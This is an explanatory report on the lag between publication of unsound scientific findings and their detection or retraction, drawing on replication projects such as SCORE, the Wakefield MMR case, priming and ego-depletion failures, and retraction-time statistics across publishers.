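# How long unsound scientific findings go undetected, and what AI research tools may do to the delay

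## What is the detection lag, and how is published science supposed to correct itself?

Some findings published in scientific journals are unsound, meaning that their evidence does not support them. The cause may be a miscalculation, an unlucky sample, a slanted analysis or invented data. Until somebody shows the problem publicly, other researchers build on the finding, and doctors or governments may act on it. The detection lag is the time from a finding's publication to the public demonstration that it is unsound. The correction lag, which can also be long, runs from that demonstration to a formal notice in the journal, or to the point at which people stop relying on the finding.

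Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of both writing and checking papers. A language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code or draft a paper. Developers usually add approval training, in which people or automated judges rate the model's outputs and the model is adjusted to make highly rated kinds of output more likely. This training rewards whatever the judges like at the time, so it does not penalize errors they overlook.

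### What peer review checks

Researchers write up a study and send it to a journal. An editor either rejects it at once or sends it to a few outside specialists, called peer reviewers, who advise on whether to publish it and what to change. The researchers revise it, sometimes several times, and the editor decides whether to publish.

Reviewers judge whether a manuscript's methods suit its question, whether its conclusions follow and whether the work is new. They seldom see the raw data or rerun the analysis. Journals rarely require authors to submit data and program code, according to *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*, an article by statisticians, so even a specialist statistical reviewer cannot vouch for the computing behind the results. Reviewers also have little time. In a *British Medical Journal* trial summarised in *Impact of interventions to improve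 the quality of peer review*, reviewers without extra training spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a manuscript.

Peer reviewers miss many flaws that are visible on the page. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which the organisers gave 607 reviewers three papers with nine major errors deliberately inserted. The reviewers found 2.6 errors on average.

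Reviewers can miss false data when they see only a trial's summary figures. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. He found false data in 44% of trials when he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, but in only 2% when he had just the summary figures that ordinary readers see. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of spreadsheets, because at first Carlisle requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. But after the journal began routinely requesting spreadsheets from the countries that sent it the most trials, the share of all submitted trials in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%.

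Asking authors for their data may be enough to bring some errors to light. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, followed 68 trials after the same journal had asked their authors for patient data. Authors supplied it for 59 trials. For six, the authors reported mistakes in their own manuscript, with no prompting beyond the request.

### Error, chance, bias and fabrication

An error is a slip, such as a wrong formula or a mislabelled column. Chance can also produce a false finding, even when nobody is at fault. Many fields call a result statistically significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time with no real effect. A hundred studies of effects that do not exist will therefore yield about five significant results, and if journals print mainly those five, readers will be badly misled.

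Biased analysis lies between accident and deceit. Researchers can usually analyse a dataset in several defensible ways, and they may report the one that favours their hypothesis without intending to mislead. Fabrication means making the data up. Carlisle describes a trial whose spreadsheet contained repeated runs of numbers, which he noticed only at the paper's fourth revision. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had invented the data for them.

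Different checks catch different faults, and researchers have been careless about naming the checks. The Center for Open Science, which runs large projects to test published research, admits in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that it had used "reproducibility" in several senses. It now defines reproducibility as getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis, robustness as getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses, and replicability as getting a similar result when testing the same question on new data.

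Suppose a study of 50 students finds that a sugary drink improves memory. Rerunning the original code on the 50 records tests reproducibility. Adjusting for age, or leaving out two extreme scores, tests robustness. Giving the drink to 500 other students tests replicability. If the result arose by chance in the original 50, it could pass the first two tests and still be false. Invented data can also pass them, since rerunning the code on the same made-up numbers gives the same answer.

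The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, has applied these checks to the social and behavioural sciences. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and found that data were available for only 24.0%. Of the 143 papers the team could assess, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. Access to data varied widely by field. University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* notes that political science and economics did best, possibly because their journals more often require authors to share data and code. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 34% of independent reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow margin, while 74% reached the same conclusion.

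Replication is the hardest of the three to interpret. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers on new data, and about half (49.3%) gave a significant result in the original direction. A finding may still be true when a replication fails. Even a replication with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in ten, the new sample or setting may differ in some important way that nobody noticed, or the replicators may make mistakes. A finding that replicates may also be false, since both studies may share the same faulty measure. The success rate depends on how replications are scored, and Tyner and colleagues got rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 scoring methods. One failed replication is a reason to doubt a finding, but settling the matter usually takes more evidence.

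### How the record gets corrected

Anyone can try to replicate a published study or, if they can get the data, reanalyse it. They can also criticise it publicly in letters to the journal, commentaries, newspapers or online. But only the journal can change the paper's official standing, and when misconduct is suspected, it usually waits for someone else to investigate.

According to the UK Research Integrity Office's *Guidance for researchers on retractions in academic journals* (2017), editors mostly lack access to all the evidence and journals lack the resources to investigate, so they rely on research institutions to hold the inquiry and tend to delay a retraction until it ends. The institution is often the accused researcher's own employer. Carlisle reports that *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities and other employers to look into suspicious trials. In one case, the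 journal was still waiting for the outcome of an investigation it had requested more than a year earlier.

Journals issue several kinds of notice, which vary in severity. For a minor flaw, the journal prints a correction. It issues an expression of concern to warn readers that a paper is in doubt while the matter is unresolved. EASE's *Retractions* (2010), a digest of guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), recommends that editors consider one when the evidence is inconclusive, the institution will not cooperate, a fair investigation is impossible or a judgement is slow to arrive. A retraction is a formal notice that a paper should no longer be relied on. The paper normally stays online, marked as retracted.

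Journals seem to make little use of expressions of concern, which could warn readers during a long wait for a retraction. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions and 2,293 expressions of concern at ten publishers between 1997 and early 2026. The count comes from a database built mainly to record retractions, so it may well miss some expressions of concern. In the same data, the typical time to retraction ranged from weeks at some publishers to years at others.

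A retraction need not mean fraud, though readers often take it that way. COPE (2020) lists miscalculation, experimental error, fabrication, plagiarism, duplicate publication and unethical research among the grounds for retraction. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the report of PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, after a statistical screen showed that random allocation would almost never produce groups like the ones in the paper. Carlisle attributes the false data he had detected in earlier work to deceit by authors, with PREDIMED as the only exception.

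### Splitting the delay

Four intervals make up the whole delay.

| Interval | What brings it to an end | Part of |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to first public doubt | Someone questions the finding in public | Detection lag |
| Doubt to decisive evidence | Public evidence strong enough that an informed reader should stop believing the claim | Detection lag |
| Evidence to formal notice | The journal publishes a retraction or other notice | Correction lag |
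| Notice to end of reliance | People stop using the finding as though it held | Correction lag |

Not every finding passes through all of them. A chance finding from an honest, competent study may never get a notice, because the authors did nothing that calls for one. Its correction lag then runs directly from the evidence against it to the point when people stop relying on it.

The second interval is harder to measure because people can disagree about when evidence became decisive. The best-known retraction in medicine is an example. On 28 February 1998, *The Lancet*, a leading British medical journal, published a report by Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors on 12 children. It proposed a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and a new syndrome of autism and bowel disease. Many of the dates below come from Brian Deer's *Timeline* (2011). Deer is a journalist whose reporting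 drove much of the case, so he is not a detached observer, but the turning points are on the public record.

The first interval, from publication to public doubt, was zero days, because a critique ran in the same issue as the paper. The journal's reviewers had raised concerns about the methods before publication, according to the Open University's account. The editor, Richard Horton, had the authors make clear that they had no proof that the vaccine caused autism, and he commissioned the critique, *Vaccine adverse events* (1998), from two American vaccine experts, Chen and DeStefano.

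For decisive evidence there are at least three candidate dates, because there were different things to decide.

| Question | Evidence | Date | Time since publication | Time to the 2010 retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does MMR cause autism? | Large population studies | From 2002 | About 4 years | About 8 years |
| Did the paper disclose who the children were and who paid? | Newspaper investigation | February 2004 | 6 years | 6 years |
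| Were the paper's statements about its methods true? | Medical regulator's findings | 28 January 2010 | Nearly 12 years | 5 days |

The 2002 date refers to the earliest large study listed in *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review that retells the affair. A Danish study of 657,461 children reached the same negative conclusion in 2019. Such studies can test claims about the vaccine, but they could not reveal whether Wakefield's team had described its 12 patients honestly.

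That question arose in February 2004, when the *Sunday Times* published Deer's report that the Legal Aid Board, a public fund for legal costs, had paid for the research and that many of the children were litigants. The next month, ten of the 13 authors retracted the section of the paper that interpreted the results, but *The Lancet* did not retract the whole paper at that time. In their own statement, the editors of The Lancet (2004) judged the paper's wording on ethics approval and patient referral "accurate". Horton said in 2010 that the evidence in 2004 had not been enough for a full retraction (PBS, 2010).

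The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, opened its hearing in July 2007 and gave its findings of fact on 28 January 2010. Five days later, The Lancet published *Retraction—Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (2010). The editors wrote that the claims about referral and ethics approval, which they had defended in 2004, were "proven to be false", contrary to an earlier investigation. For that investigation, they cited a 2004 statement from the medical school and hospital trust where the work had taken place. Six years of the delay therefore came after an inquiry had examined both claims and reached the wrong conclusions.

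Of the three datings, 2002 fits the definition of the detection lag best, because it concerns the claim that people were acting on. By that date, the detection lag was about four years, and the journal took another eight to issue its retraction notice. Counting only from publication to retraction gives twelve years and doesn't show which part of the system was slow. The notice also contains no verdict on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, so a parent who wanted to know could have learned it only from the population studies.

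The harm came before the retraction. By January 2003, amid newspaper campaigns in Wakefield's support, vaccination among two-year-olds had fallen to 78.9%, below the 92% that the Department of Health considered necessary to protect the population. In April 2006, Britain recorded its first death from measles in 14 years.

*Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) traces reliance on Wakefield's paper through 1,153 works that cite it. Most of them (72.7%) cited it to dispute it, and this was true from the beginning, so a high citation count never indicated high trust. Only 94 works affirmed it, and Wakefield was an author of 15 of those, but 45 of the 94 appeared in 2004 or later. Among works from 2011 to 2018, 28.3% mentioned neither the partial retraction nor the full one. That share fell over time, to seven of 61 works in 2018,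 eight years after the full retraction.

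## How long does it take to learn that a published result does not replicate?

Critics challenged Wakefield's paper on the day it appeared. Most unsound findings get no such attention, and many come from honest studies that no regulator or newspaper has reason to investigate. Readers of those studies learn of the problem when somebody repeats the work on new participants and publishes the result. This took five to eighteen years in three well-known cases from psychology, although an ordinary laboratory could have afforded to repeat any of the original studies.

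### Elderly priming (1996)

In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students who unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor than students who had seen neutral words. Psychologists call this priming, in which exposure to an idea is supposed to change later behaviour without the person noticing. The paper contained two such studies with 30 participants each. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A d of 0.8 counts as large, and the two studies gave 1.04 and 0.79.

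*Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on the Replication Index blog, which criticizes weak evidence in psychology, gathers later studies that compared words related to old age with neutral words.

| Year | Effect of elderly words (d) | What the paper presented |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.25 and 0.29 | People speed up after judging a particular old person |
| 2002 | 0.57 and 0.54 | Priming works on self-conscious people |
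| 2006 | 0.23 | Words about youth make people walk faster |
| 2008 | −0.05 | Priming depends on the rule for stopping a word puzzle |
| 2011 | 0.70 | A successful replication |

None of the four studies from 1998 to 2008 found a significant overall difference between the effects of words about old age and neutral words. They did find that priming depended on some further condition. This was a publishable discovery, so four failures to reproduce the basic effect were published as refinements of it. The 1998 team noticed the failure and blamed an extra task in their own procedure. Bargh later cited three of the four papers in his defence.

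Other failures never reached a journal. The psychologist Matthew Lieberman wrote in 2012 that several laboratories, including his own, had tried and failed to replicate the walking study, but that unreviewed results were hard to interpret. Journals rarely accepted failed replications, so these results had little chance of being reviewed. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) counted two earlier replications in 16 years, neither of them exact.

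Doyen and colleagues published their own study in January 2012. They tested 120 students, timing them with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, so the primed students were slightly faster, the opposite of the predicted effect. In a second experiment, the researchers led half of the experimenters to expect slow walking and half to expect fast walking. The sensors recorded slower walking by primed students only when the experimenter expected it.

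Bargh replied that his experimenters had not known who was primed, that too many age-related words might have alerted the Belgian students, and that Belgians might not link old age with slowness. The last two points are versions of an objection raised against almost every failed replication, that the context had changed. National Geographic's *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor* pointed out that Bargh's own guide to priming methods predicted a stronger effect from more words. The Brussels team had also chosen some of its words by asking 80 people what they associated with old age. The team later ran another replication to address Bargh's criticisms, and it also failed.

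The wider record counts even more strongly against the objection. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) found 70 close replications of priming studies of this general kind. Of the 18 that included an author of the original paper, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was almost exactly zero (d = 0.002). Original authors may know an unwritten detail of the procedure, or they may be biased towards success, and the figures don't show which. But in either case, a reader has little reason to rely on an effect that no independent team can produce.

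By a rough calculation, a study of 120 people would almost certainly have detected effects as large as Bargh's, so the claim as published was in serious doubt by January 2012, after 16 years. The same study had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.42, which is Replication Index's estimate from the literature up to 2012 after correcting for unpublished failures. The uncertainty around that estimate runs from just below zero to 0.71. Settling the smaller claim would have taken only about 400 participants, enough for a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40. In 2012 Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who had promoted priming in a bestselling book, urged its leading researchers to replicate their results together, but the collaboration never happened.

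### Ego depletion (1998) and power posing (2010)

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of cookies and chocolates and made some of them eat radishes instead. The radish eaters then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 for those who had eaten the sweets. The idea spread through follow-up studies, most of them small, and in 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and got an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations.

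An average of published tests can be misleading if journals leave out failed tests. In 2014 Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalysed the same collection, found strong signs that failures were missing, and concluded that the true effect might be zero. Hagger then led a preregistered test, in which the researchers registered a fixed plan before collecting data. The test ran in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an effect size of 0.04. It was published in 2016, 18 years after the first paper.

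Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the computer task in Hagger's test was a poor way to exhaust anyone's self-control. The objection was reasonable, and Vohs, unlike Bargh, led a new test, with procedures chosen after consulting experts on the theory. The test covered 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, and its results, published in 2021, showed an effect of 0.06. A separate project in 12 laboratories found 0.10. A small effect may exist, but not one close to 0.62. Treating the 2021 results as the decisive evidence would lengthen the lag to 23 years.

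Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published their paper on power posing in 2010. In their study of 42 people, holding expansive postures for two minutes raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. Cuddy's 2012 talk on the subject drew many millions of viewers. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues published a test on 200 people that found no effect on hormones or risk-taking, though posers did report feeling slightly more powerful. Carney said in 2016 that she no longer believed in the effect and described flaws in how the original team had collected and analysed its data. A set of preregistered studies in 2017 again found a change in how powerful people said they felt, but no reliable change in what they did. For the claims about hormones and risk-taking, the lag was five years, or seven if measured to the preregistered studies.

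Power posing may have been discredited faster because it was published later. By 2015 psychologists were expecting replications to fail, and journals had begun to publish the failures. These three cases are famous because they failed to replicate, so they can't tell us what is typical, and some findings have lasted far longer. In 1979 two psychologists reported that people who had read hostile phrases judged a stranger as more hostile. *A multi-site collaborative study of the hostile priming effect* reports that a test in many laboratories in 2018, 39 years later, closely followed the original methods and found an effect of nearly zero. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a running list of psychological effects that have been retested, lists 7,373 participants for that test and 96 for each of the original experiments.

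### Testing papers chosen by rule

To learn about ordinary papers, researchers had to stop choosing studies for their fame. In the first large project, some 270 psychologists repeated 100 studies from three journals' 2008 issues. They judged 39% of the replications successful, and the effects they found were on average about half the original size. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 studies from the two most prestigious general journals, using samples about five times as large as the originals. Eight of the 21 failed to replicate, so the journals' prestige offered little protection.

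Replication was slower and harder in cancer biology. The organisers of one project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, but eight years later they had finished 50 experiments from 23 papers. The papers left out details needed to repeat the experiments, and some of the original laboratories did not supply them. The New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of the results held up.

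| Project | Papers published | Results | Age of papers at the result | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2008 | 2015 | About 7 years | 39 of 100 |
| Economics experiments | 2011–2014 | 2016 | 2–5 years | 11 of 18 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 2010–2015 | 2018 | 3–8 years | 13 of 21 |
| Cancer biology | 2010–2012 | 2021 | 9–11 years | Under half of results |
| SCORE | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 8–17 years | 49% of 164 papers |

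The ages in this table depend on which years the organisers chose and how fast they worked, so they don't measure how long a bad result normally goes undetected. For most of these papers, nobody else planned a replication, so without the project the wait would have been longer, perhaps endless.

### SCORE's replications

SCORE, the DARPA programme introduced earlier, is the broadest of these projects. It began in 2019 and published its main results on 1 April 2026. Its teams retested 274 claims from 164 papers. Outside reviewers, and those original authors who agreed to take part, examined the study designs in advance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that half of the papers replicated (55% when counted by claim), 40% showed no significant effect, and the remaining 10% or so produced a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern.

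The typical effect was also smaller in the replications. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with the other, so that share fell from about 6% to about 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs about 120 people if the correlation is 0.25 and about 780 if it is 0.10. A researcher who chose a sample size based on the published figure would therefore probably have found no effect and not known why.

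Some shrinkage is expected even when effects are real, because a study is more likely to reach significance when luck has inflated its result. If only significant results are retested, the new measurements will be smaller on average. SCORE retested only positive claims, but this added little to the selection that had already happened before publication. In a subsample of 200 papers where the team recorded every claim, 89.6% of the claims were significant. Selection for significance explains why published effects are too large, but readers who believed them were still misled about their size.

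Some of the failed replications probably missed real effects. The SCORE team reports a median power of 99.6%, which is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But if the true correlation were only 0.10, the median replication, with 545 participants, would detect it about 65% of the time.

SCORE's replication rate depends heavily on the criterion, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 methods. The lowest rate comes from asking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's margin of error, a test that a replication can fail by finding a *stronger* effect. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data and asking whether the combined result is significant, which counts the original data as evidence for their own replication. Requiring a significant result in the original direction gives a rate in the middle of the 13. This yes-or-no test is crude, but neither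 extreme seems to better answer what most readers want to know.

Changed contexts are a harder problem for SCORE than for priming, because many SCORE papers concern politics, markets or schools. Suppose a 2009 American study used President Obama as its example of a leader. A replicator could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the claim. SCORE's teams used original materials where they could and put such decisions through review. Some of the failures may still reflect changes in the world since the original study. If so, the original paper had usually made a more general claim than its evidence could support, and readers elsewhere would have been wrong to apply that claim.

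The 164 papers are also an imperfect sample. The programme drew 3,900 papers at random and made 1,500 eligible, but teams took on only the studies they had the skills and money to repeat. Expensive research may replicate better or worse than cheap research, and we can't tell which from SCORE.

### Checks that need no new data

Rerunning an analysis on the original data is much quicker than waiting for new data, but SCORE's reproducibility checks reached readers just as late as its replications. Only about a quarter of the papers had data available. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the rates fell to 38% and 11%. These lower rates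 may reflect gaps in the papers' descriptions as much as mistakes in their results.

Miske and colleagues found that for more than 60% of papers with shared data and code, analysts had to do little more than run the code to check the results. A reader could have done this in the week of publication. Most papers could not be checked this way, and access to data varied widely by field. Authors' data were available for 54% of political science papers, 39% of economics papers and 3% of education papers.

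Robustness checks also use existing data, though they take more labour. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* reports 504 reanalyses of 100 studies by 457 analysts, with at least five analysts working independently on most claims. About three-quarters of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion in only 34 of the 100 studies, although a majority agreed in 80. Agreement was higher for experiments than for observational studies, where analysts have more choices to make. Analysts with more expertise were no more likely to agree with the original conclusion. The true level of disagreement may be higher, because the analysts had seen the published paper and the team had already dropped studies whose original results it could not reproduce.

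The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others. A quick rerun of the code therefore can't replace a slow replication.

None of this evidence covers papers published after 2018, and practice has arguably improved since then. More journals now require authors to share data and code, and some rerun the analysis before publication. Data sharing also rose over the decade of papers SCORE covered, but replication rates showed no significant trend by year of publication. It is not known whether the later reforms have raised those rates. If the next programme takes seven years, as SCORE did, its results for today's papers will come in the 2030s.

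### How rarely anyone tries

Outside these projects, a published finding will most likely never get a direct test. Matthew Makel, Jonathan Plucker and Boyd Hegarty estimated in 2012 that about 1% of the articles published in 100 leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications. A later count for education gave 0.13%. Even SCORE, with 865 researchers and military research money, completed replications for only 164 of its 1,500 eligible papers. Few findings in psychology have drawn more argument than elderly priming, yet the replication database behind FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior* records just two attempts to replicate that paper, from 2011 and 2012, though this is certainly an undercount.

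Long delays also occur in other sciences. In 1976 archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile and dated it to about 14,500 years ago, far earlier than other known evidence of people in the Americas. The New York Times reports that almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work. In March 2026 that team dated the occupation to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute the new dates, so the site's age remains unsettled.

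### What people could predict before the test

Replications are scarce partly because they take time and money, so it would help to know which papers most need one. Researchers already seem to know a fair amount about this. In a prediction market on replications, participants trade contracts that pay $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it fails, and the final price serves as the predicted probability. Gordon (2019) pooled four earlier projects and found that the markets predicted 75 of 103 outcomes correctly (73%), compared with 66% for a simple survey of the same kind of people. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports that the forecasters were too optimistic, with an average belief about ten percentage points above the actual replication rate.

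SCORE used two methods to predict whether claims from 3,000 papers would replicate. One group ran markets and paid surveys, while the other had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% and 78%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Those figures use whichever scoring measure suited each method best. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives medians of 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups, based on just 37 replications. With so few replications, chance alone could move such a figure by about 14 points in either direction. The New York Times describes a check against 132 replications in which experts were also right about three-quarters of the time, which makes the general level of accuracy easier to believe.

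These forecasts matter for the detection lag because they were collected at least three years before the replication results came out. *repliCATS-SCORE* dates the programme that collected them to 2019–2022. Much of the evidence the forecasters used, such as sample size and the strength of the statistics, had presumably been visible since each paper appeared. Part of the delay therefore arose because nobody collected and published the doubts that informed readers already had, or would have had if asked. This explains only part of the delay, because forecasters in 2019 had lived through a decade of failed replications that a reader in 2009 had not seen.

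A forecast that is wrong one time in four justifies testing a finding sooner, but not discarding it. SCORE's automated forecasts were less reliable than its human ones. People also do worse on the newest research, where early warning would help most. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), researchers asked people to predict whether claims from pandemic papers not yet peer reviewed would replicate, then ran 29 new replications. Experienced judges had an average accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for giving every claim even odds.

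## How long does it take to retract a paper?

Retractions cover a narrower set of unsound papers than failed replications do, mostly those with serious errors or misconduct. But every retracted paper has a publication date and a retraction date, so researchers can measure the delay for tens of thousands of papers. This delay includes the whole detection lag and the part of the correction lag up to the journal's notice.

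The usual estimate of the time to retract a paper is about two years. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati et al., 2026) found a median of about 2.0 years for papers from the most recent decade. *Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) analysed 25,480 retracted research articles from the database of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. It found a median of 640 days but a mean of 1,045 days, or nearly three years.

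The mean is higher than the median because a minority of papers take a very long time to retract. A quarter of the articles were retracted in less than 285 days, and another quarter took more than 1,387 days. One took 81 years, as long as 46 articles at the median combined. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1,225 days, which is larger than the mean, so an average is a poor predictor of how long any single paper will take.

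### Publishers and bulk retractions

These overall figures hide large differences between publishers, which Oppenlaender measured at ten of them.

| Publisher | Retractions | Median delay (days) | Middle half of delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 | 29–60 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 | 189–189 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 | 378–621 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 | 139–1,368 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 | 264–1,400 |
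| IOS Press | 1,671 | 651 | 386–1,092 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 758 | 266–1,267 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 818 | 422–1,217 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 | 409–1,938 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 | 512–2,865 |

The three fastest publishers are fast largely because they retracted papers in bulk. ACM, a computing society, issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two sets of conference papers. As a result, the middle half of its delays are all 189 days. Hindawi's retractions surged in 2022 and 2023, after Wiley bought the company and investigated its journals. Many of those papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated manuscripts. Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* attributes a fifth of retractions in health and basic life science between 2016 and 2025 to paper mills.

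Hindawi and IEEE, an engineering society, together issued 47% of the retractions in the table, so they lower any pooled retraction time. The overall mean, calculated from Oppenlaender's mean for each publisher, is about 759 days. Without Hindawi and IEEE, it is about 1,148 days. Some researchers remove bulk retractions before their analysis. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) excludes all of them, including more than 1,200 abstracts that one conference retracted in 2011.

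The higher figure is probably the better guide for an ordinary flawed paper. Nearly all of ACM's notices cite compromised peer review and none cites a problem with the results, so its 189-day figure doesn't show how long it takes to retract a false result. IEEE's 41-day figure is even harder to interpret, because 9,526 of its notices give little or no information about the reason for retraction.

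A long delay isn't always a bad sign. PLoS, a nonprofit publisher, has the longest median delay, at 4.3 years. Oppenlaender takes this to mean that PLoS resolves cases slowly, but it could also mean that it rechecks old papers more often. A publisher that never rechecked papers more than a year old would have a very short median delay, but would leave many unsound older papers uncorrected.

### Reasons and fields

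Fraudulent papers take the longest to retract. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted papers indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Papers with fabricated or falsified data took an average of 47 months to retract, compared with about 26 months for papers with errors, plagiarism or duplicated content.

Repeat offenders explain part of the difference. When investigators catch one fraudulent paper, they often go back through the author's earlier work and find more. The delay averaged 52 months for authors with more than five retractions, compared with 28 months for everyone else. Of the fraudulent papers that went at least five years before being retracted, only about a tenth came from authors with a single retraction.

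Joëts and Mignon found a similar order with newer data. Compared with papers withdrawn for no specified reason, those with data problems took 51% longer to retract and plagiarised papers 12.5% longer, while papers with faulty references took 17% less time. This fits the idea that the delay depends on what a critic needs to see. A reader can check a reference using the paper alone, but often needs the raw data to show that results were invented. Retractions also took longer when the journal or publisher investigated and when papers had more authors.

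A journal's prestige makes little difference to how long a retraction takes. Steen and colleagues found that journals with high impact factors, whose papers are cited often, retracted fraudulent papers sooner, but impact factor explained only about 1% of the variation in delay. Joëts and Mignon found that predatory publishers, which charge authors fees and skip proper review, retracted papers 24% faster than others. They suggest that the flaws in such papers are easier to spot.

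Evidence on differences between fields is weaker. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median of 18 months, and *Temporal Trends, Characteristics, and Citations of Retracted Articles in Cardiovascular Medicine* reports that 42% of cardiology retractions came within a year and 77% within five years. Two versions of Joëts and Mignon's study, which compares a wider range of fields, give different results. The 2025 working paper found no significant differences between fields overall. The later journal version, as quoted in *The long persistence of retracted 'zombie' papers* (2026), says that biomedical papers are generally retracted faster than those in the social sciences and humanities.

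The working paper's result was close to inevitable because the paper compared every other field with geography, which supplied only about five papers (0.02% of the sample). With so small a baseline, even large differences could fail to reach statistical significance. The published claim is therefore more credible, though it still covers only the papers that were retracted in each field.

Retractions of COVID-19 papers seem to have been unusually fast. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024) reports a mean time to retraction of 8.0 months. Intense public attention probably sped up retractions, but the oldest of these papers were only about four years old when the study appeared, so it could not have included longer delays.

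### From the first public doubt to the retraction

Publication and retraction dates don't show when someone first raised a concern about a paper. One indication is the date of the paper's first comment on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, often under pseudonyms. In November 2026, PubPeer released figures for 20,784 papers that had received comments before they were retracted. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports that the median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months. For expressions of concern, which are milder warnings than retractions, the median was 11 months.

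If the whole process takes about two years, roughly half of that time may pass before anyone publicly questions these papers, and the rest before the journal acts. This split is approximate because the two medians come from different groups of papers. The first comment may also have been a minor query, and someone may already have complained to the journal privately.

Most retracted papers had no such warning. Retraction Watch counts 59,843 retractions since PubPeer opened in October 2012, so about 35% followed a comment there. The share is higher for highly cited papers. *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026) examines 800 papers with at least 100 citations that publishers retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025, and finds that 58% already had PubPeer comments. Ten volunteers posted the first criticism of 27% of the 800.

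### Papers that nobody has caught yet

All these studies count only papers that journals have already retracted. This makes the delay look shorter than it is, most of all for recent papers.

Suppose that every flawed paper has a 10% chance of retraction each year. After one year 90% remain unretracted, after two years 81%, and after *t* years 0.9 to the power *t*. Half have been retracted after 6.6 years, which is the true median. If a researcher collects the data five years after publication, journals will have retracted only 41% of the flawed papers (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). The researcher sees only these, and half of them were retracted within about 2.2 years, so the study reports a median of 2.2 years instead of 6.6.

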